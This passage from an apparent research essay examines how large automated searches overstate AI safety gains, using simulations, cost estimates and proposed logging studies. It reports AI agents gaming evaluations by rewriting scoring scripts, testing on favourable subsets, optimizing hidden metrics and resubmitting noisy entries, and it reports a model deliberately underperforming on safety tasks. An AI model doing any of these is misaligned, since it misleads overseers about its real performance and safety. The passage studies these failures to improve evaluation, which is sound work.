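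Elsewhere agents have cheated more, usually where they had more control over the evaluation. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gave agents a few hours to improve small models. The agents knew that training on test data was forbidden and mostly obeyed, but in ten-hour runs GPT-5.1 Codex Max gamed a tool-use benchmark with three of the four models it trained. In a pilot for *Automating ML for Science* (2026), agents tried to improve published results on 12 scientific tasks, using the original researchers' code and reporting their own scores. They gamed the evaluation severely on 5 of the 12, for example by testing on a favourable subset or rewriting the scoring script. According to the paper, this need not be deliberate, because many of the repositories had no clear metric or fixed test set.

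An agent can also make a score too low. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) reports that OpenAI caught its model GPT-6 Astra deliberately underperforming on safety research tasks. A search by such an agent would understate how much safer a model could become, and retesting the best-scoring experiment would not reveal that.

Arcadia Impact, a group that runs its own automated alignment experiments, examined the logs of three runs in detail. In each run, four to six Claude agents worked for up to about 16 hours and submitted ideas with results. A program scored the submissions on a hidden metric and posted them to a leaderboard. The researchers also paused copies of the agents' conversations to ask the agents what they were trying to do.

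In one run the agents had to teach a model bundles of invented concepts without making it less coherent. The score rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. But the logs showed that one agent had stopped using the public metric and optimized the hidden one directly. Another realized that the differences among its best results were mostly noise, and submitted more than ten near-identical versions because only its highest score would count. The researchers judged that this didn't spoil the overall result. But the agents had used the hidden metric to guide their search, so without a separate test the logs can't show how much of the final score was luck.

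In another run, agents wrote a blog post arguing a set position, and AI judges scored the drafts. The agents submitted the same text repeatedly, which showed how noisy the scores were. One text scored 5.75 and then 3.0, while scores across all drafts ranged from 3.0 to 7.33. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The researchers asked the agents to try something new, changed the scoring weights and supplied a better draft, but each time the agents went back to resubmitting. A repeat with a different Claude model had the same result. The researchers acknowledge that assigning a fixed conclusion may have encouraged this.

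In the most successful run, the metric stopped being useful at once because the first submissions already reached the top score. The task was to give a model a hidden behaviour that survives later training. The agents devised harder tests and used them to find a method that worked, and they did much the same when the researchers ran the task again. There was no hidden score that could overstate or confirm the result, so the researchers had to check it by reading the agents' work. This was slow because the agents' descriptions of their experiments became harder to understand as the run went on.

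## How large a gap to expect at realistic numbers of experiments

In the sycophancy example with normal errors, the winner among 100 methods scores 4.9 points too high. Automated searches already try more than 100 methods, and they are so cheap that cost alone won't limit their size.

### How many candidates a team can afford

Five agents working for up to 48 hours use at most 240 agent-hours, so 150 scored methods take about 1.6 agent-hours each. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs roughly $4 an hour for the language model but not the graphics processor, or about $6 per method. Wen and colleagues paid about $22 per agent-hour with computing included, or about $35 per method.

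Researchers at the leading companies spend far more than this every day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in September that its median researcher used more than $600 of coding agents a day in mid-August, at the prices outside customers pay. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the median had reached $2,400 by October, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives $23,000 for the heaviest users. The Rundown AI also reports an average of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per researcher per day. Dividing $2,400 by those 45.6 hours gives about $53 per agent-hour, or $84 per candidate. This is a crude but useful upper estimate of the price, because it divides a median by an average and OpenAI's agents do many other things.

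A daily budget of $2,400 therefore buys between 29 and 375 candidates. Spending it all on one search for 20 working days would buy roughly 600 to 7,500. A range of 150 to 1,600 candidates per search seems reasonable for now. The lower figure is the size of the published searches, and the upper one is about the number of methods in Chen and colleagues' whole study. Searches on large models are still near the bottom of this range or below it. The one on an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 had only about 50 candidates.

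A plausible larger range is 100,000 to 1,000,000 candidates. At $6 to $35 each, 100,000 candidates would cost $0.6 million to $3.5 million in agent time. At half an hour each, their training runs would take about 70 processors a month. A million candidates would need about 700 processors for the same month, a small part of what a large AI company owns. Wen and colleagues imagine thousands of agents working in parallel. At 1.6 hours per candidate, a thousand agents could test 100,000 candidates in a week and a million in a little over two months.

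How soon anyone will do this is guesswork. Emberson's data note for the research group Epoch AI, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, describes recent growth. If spending on searches grew as fast, a search could go from 1,600 candidates to 100,000 in six months. Growth like that rarely lasts, and OpenAI expects computing power to become a tighter limit as other bottlenecks ease. Runs may also need to be longer than the assumed half hour, since Chen and colleagues point out that some failures may appear only when a model works on a task for days. Each candidate would then take far longer to test, and n would be correspondingly smaller.

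The number of distinct candidates grows more slowly than the number tried. Chen and colleagues sorted the agents' jailbreak methods into eight families and used entropy to measure how evenly the agents used them. Eight equally used families would score 3 bits. By the second half of a run, the agents scored about 0.4 bits, equivalent to 1.3 equally used families. Starting the five agents from five different human ideas raised the initial score from 1.5 bits to 1.9, but that advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. Estimates that treat every candidate as independent are therefore upper limits on the gap that chance alone can produce.

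### The sycophancy example at four sizes

The first case is the example unchanged, with normal errors and all candidates tested once on 400 questions. In the second, the team retests the winner on many new questions of the same kind, which removes the noise but leaves the systematic error.

The third case adds rare flaws to the first. However safe the model is, each candidate has a one-in-1,000 chance of a flaw that produces a perfect score. The earlier version of this case had no other errors, so its numbers were slightly different.

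In the fourth case, the team tests ten candidates per round, always on new questions, and starts each round from the last winner. Real improvement must eventually run out, so suppose this kind of training can remove at most 10 of the 30 points of caving. The SD of true improvement starts at 2 points and shrinks in proportion to the caving that training can still remove. The SD of systematic error stays at 1 point because there is always another way to look good on the test. The search stops when the score is perfect.

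The table gives expected values in percentage points.

| Case | n = 150 | n = 1,600 | n = 100,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal errors: true improvement | 3.3 | 4.2 | 5.5 | 6.1 |
| Normal errors: gap | 5.2 | 6.6 | 8.6 | 9.5 |
| Same winner, retested: gap | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Rare flaws: true improvement | 2.8 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Rare flaws: gap | 8.6 | 25.3 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
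| Repeated rounds: true improvement | 7.9 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Repeated rounds: gap | 11.8 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |

With normally distributed errors, going from 150 candidates to a million, more than 6,000 times as many, raises the gap by only 84%. The model also gets safer as the search grows. If these were the only errors, a team could run the largest search it could afford, retest the winner, and report a figure that overstates safety by about 1.5 points.

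Rare flaws can make the gap much larger. At 150 candidates the average gap is 8.6, but no single search produces that gap. In 86% of searches no flawed model wins and the gap is about 5, while in the other 14% a flawed model wins and the gap is 30. At 1,600 candidates a flawed model wins 80% of the time. Retesting on new questions of the same kind doesn't help, because a flawed model gets a perfect score on those too.

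Up to 150 candidates, repeated rounds improve safety the most. At 150 they also produce the largest gap, 11.8 points, of which 8.6 are systematic error that a retest would not remove. After roughly 350 candidates the search reaches a perfect score. The model then never caves on the test but still caves 21% of the time in real use. Trying more candidates after that makes no difference, because the score can no longer distinguish between them. If training could remove all 30 points, the search would end with a gap of about 12 points instead of 21.

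### The inputs that matter most

The number of candidates has little effect in the first two cases. The size of the systematic error, which is uncertain, matters much more. Raising its SD from 1 point to 3 increases the gap that remains after a retest at n = 1,600 from 1.1 points to 7.1, a far larger effect than multiplying the number of candidates by several thousand. It also reduces the winner's true improvement from 4.2 points to 3.2.

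The frequency of flaws determines how many candidates a search can try before it stops being useful. If one candidate in 100,000 were flawed instead of one in 1,000, the gaps in the table would be 5.2, 7.0, 22.1 and 30.0, so the search would be nearly harmless at today's sizes but useless at a million candidates.

The spread of true improvement among candidates depends on what the agents may change. Chen and colleagues reran their sycophancy search under several restrictions. Agents limited to ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with any training data they chose to build, closed only 4.5% of the distance to a perfect score. Also allowing a KL penalty raised this to 18.7%, and removing all restrictions raised it to 26.4%. These are the best scores from each search on a single failure, so they contain some luck, but the differences are large. The team that reached 4.5% had tried more methods than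 any other, but that did not make up for having a poor set of methods to choose from.

Researchers have measured some of these inputs well and others hardly at all. They can calculate the noise from questions and answers, and they have measured the noise from judges and training seeds. A leaderboard shows the combined spread of the target and the systematic error, but the published searches provide little evidence of how much of that spread comes from each.

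The team that optimized on a single prompt-injection benchmark gained almost nothing on two others. Systematic error made up nearly all of the gain that survived a retest in that experiment, compared with a fifth in the sycophancy example, so an SD of 1 point is much too optimistic for a search on one benchmark. Searches on three to five varied benchmarks probably do better, since their winners improved on a hidden benchmark for all ten failures.

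The jailbreak searches on single benchmarks give a rough idea of how common flaws can be. Of the 453 methods that Chen and colleagues trained and scored, 48 (about one in nine) failed the checks on general ability and on refusing harmless requests. Methods that refused too much often scored higher than those that passed. Without the checks, a search over only 20 methods would contain at least one of these failures 89% of the time. The researchers knew to check for this flaw, but nobody can measure how common flaws are when no check looks for them. Even for flaws that are checked, finding none in one search is weak evidence about larger ones. If an inspection of all 1,601 methods had found no flaw of some kind, the true rate could still be as high as 0.19%, which would mean 190 flawed methods in a search over 100,000.

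### What a good score can prove

All of this assumes a known target and a test that measures it imperfectly. Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, think the hardest part of alignment research comes later, when a developer has to estimate how likely it is that the next model is secretly pursuing its own goals. No benchmark measures that probability, so the developer has to infer it from many proxies. They call this a *hard-to-supervise fuzzy task*, meaning one that has no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. They argue that automated research could therefore produce a convincing but badly mistaken safety assessment even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

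Bowkis and colleagues argue in part that optimization concentrates errors where reviewers miss them. Suppose that 100 pieces of research each contain an error, obvious in 90 of them and subtle in 10, and that reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones. Nine obvious and eight subtle errors remain. The review has removed 83% of the errors, but the proportion that are subtle has risen from 10% to 47%. If the agents then learn from what reviewers accept, they will make fewer of the errors that reviewers catch and keep making the rest. Bowkis and colleagues add that agents may make mistakes unlike any a human would make, and that a large volume of work puts reviewers under pressure to hurry.

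The other part concerns adding up the evidence. They imagine ten papers that each suggest a model is not scheming and that all rest on the same unproven theory of how models behave. As an invented example, suppose each paper's result is three times as likely if the model is safe as if it is scheming. If the papers were independent, they would multiply the odds of safety by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. But suppose there is a 20% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the papers would have come out the same way whether or not the model was scheming. The ten papers then multiply the odds by only about 5, and a thousand more like them would not raise that figure. Starting from even odds, the chance that the model is scheming is about 17%, compared with about 0.002% if the papers are treated as independent. The shared theory has the same effect here as systematic error in a benchmark.

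According to Bowkis and colleagues, agents that design their own metrics would make both problems worse, because any flaw in a metric affects all the research that optimizes it. Later experiments expose such mistakes in most sciences, but in alignment a mistake could go undetected until a dangerous model is released.

Chen and colleagues reply that they chose failures that public benchmarks already measure, so fixed tests can show whether a method works, without anyone having to persuade a reviewer. As evidence, they report that the winning methods held up on a hidden benchmark, in open-ended audits and on larger models. They concede that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to check.

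That evidence is good, but it still depends on human judgement in the choice of tests. The researchers admitted a benchmark after reading roughly 25 of its examples and 25 model answers. If all 25 examples look right, the share of bad ones could still be as high as 11%. They also chose each hidden benchmark to test the same mechanism as the visible ones. They treat lying under pressure and lying on instruction as different mechanisms, for example, and a fix for one is not expected to cure the other. The hidden benchmark can therefore confirm that a method generalizes within one kind of deception, which is all it was meant to show. The parts of the system are also not independent in the sense that Bowkis and colleagues care about, because the researcher agents, the monitor that approves their code, the auditor and the audit's judge are all versions of Claude. A blind spot that these models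 share would go unnoticed at every stage, though nobody has shown that there is one.

In a 2025 essay on whether AI can safely automate alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith narrows the disagreement by sorting research according to how people judge it. They judge *number-go-up* work by whether a clear metric improved. In *normal science*, they ask whether a result is interesting, whether a hypothesis fits the data and what it predicts. They have to judge *conceptual research* by thinking about it, without experiments or proofs, and that method has a much poorer record. Carlsmith counts most empirical alignment work as normal science and is fairly optimistic about it. He would have automated empirical researchers do a great deal of work on tools for judging the rest, such as methods for supervising AI with AI, studies of how training generalizes, and ways to detect scheming.

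Chen and colleagues' agents were doing number-go-up research. Checking whether their score measured what it was meant to is normal science, and the human researchers did that themselves with audits and hidden benchmarks. Bowkis and colleagues worry mostly about the third group and about the step from the second to the third. They object to Carlsmith's plan because a team can't check whether skill at the easy tasks carries over to the hard ones unless it can already judge the hard ones. For example, a model that learns to predict the results of honesty tests learns only as much about honesty as the tests measure. Carlsmith replies that other fields face much the same obstacle, so a lot of effort will go into removing it, but he allows that alignment may be harder to judge than most fields and that the solutions may come too late.

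Both sides can be right about their own cases. For a well-understood failure and a search over 150 methods, a second, different test can probably reveal the gap. For the claim that a model is safe overall, the relevant error is the one that all the tests share, which can't be estimated from the table above. Bowkis and colleagues show that the usual checks would miss this error if it were large, but not that it is large.

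### Measuring the target throughout a search

For a particular metric, a team could replace most of these assumptions with data by running a search as usual and logging every candidate in order, with its score and trained weights. At n = 10, 30, 100, 300 and so on, the team would test the best-scoring candidate so far on fresh questions from the same benchmark. It would also run an independent test on that candidate that has a different format, writers and judge and ideally resembles real use. The agents would not see either result.

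This gives three curves. The gap between the leader's original score and its score on fresh questions comes from noise and from reusing the test. The gap between its scores on the fresh questions and the independent test is systematic error, if the two tests are equally hard for the untrained model. If the independent curve turns down while the others keep rising, the search has reached overoptimization at the n where the downturn begins.

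The extra testing would be cheap, because only the leaders need it. When candidates are independent, the lead changes hands only about 8 times in 1,600 candidates and about 14 times in a million. A log also allows a team to estimate shorter searches without running them. If it holds N independent candidates, the one ranked r from the top would win a random search over m of them with probability

C(N − r, m − 1)/C(N, m)

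where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. Averaging the independent test results with these weights gives the expected target at any m. With a log of 1,600 candidates, the top 30 account for about 95% of the weight at m = 150, so few models need the expensive test. This shortcut fails when agents learn from earlier results, as they usually do, because a random subset is then not a search that could have happened. In that case the team has to repeat whole searches.

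In the normal-errors case, the winner's true improvement varies by about 1.6 points from one search to the next, while going from 150 candidates to 1,600 raises it by 0.9 points on average. Detecting a difference that small would take around 50 searches of each size, and most of the work is in this repetition. The failures that worry people most would show up in fewer searches, since a flawed winner's true improvement falls 30 points short of its score.

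Chen and colleagues already have much of what such a study needs. Besides the main experiment, they ran 30 searches in which the agents chose their own direction, covering seven failures, and the agents' forum keeps a snapshot of the code behind every result. Retraining the leader of each search at n = 10, 30, 100 and 150 would take at most 120 half-hour training runs. Each model could then be given the 100 audits they used to compare leaderboard positions. The audit's 1-to-10 scale would not give the gap in percentage points, but it would show whether the leaders were still getting safer as n grew.

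Wen and colleagues also argue for logs, but their reason is that later agents could learn from failed ideas. Agents record every failure by default, which human researchers seldom do. Outsiders could use the same logs to count how many candidates a published winner was chosen from.

The experiment would address Bowkis and colleagues' concern only if the independent test did not rely on the assumptions it is meant to check. They suggest using problems whose answers someone already knows. Researchers could give agents finished research projects that are more recent than the agents' training data, or problems that a specialist can mark and a layperson can't. They also propose having one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers while a second team, with its own agents, tries to find them. Recording the share of planted errors that survive as the collection grows would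 show how undetected error changes with the size of a body of research, much as the curve against n shows how the gap changes with the number of experiments in a single search.
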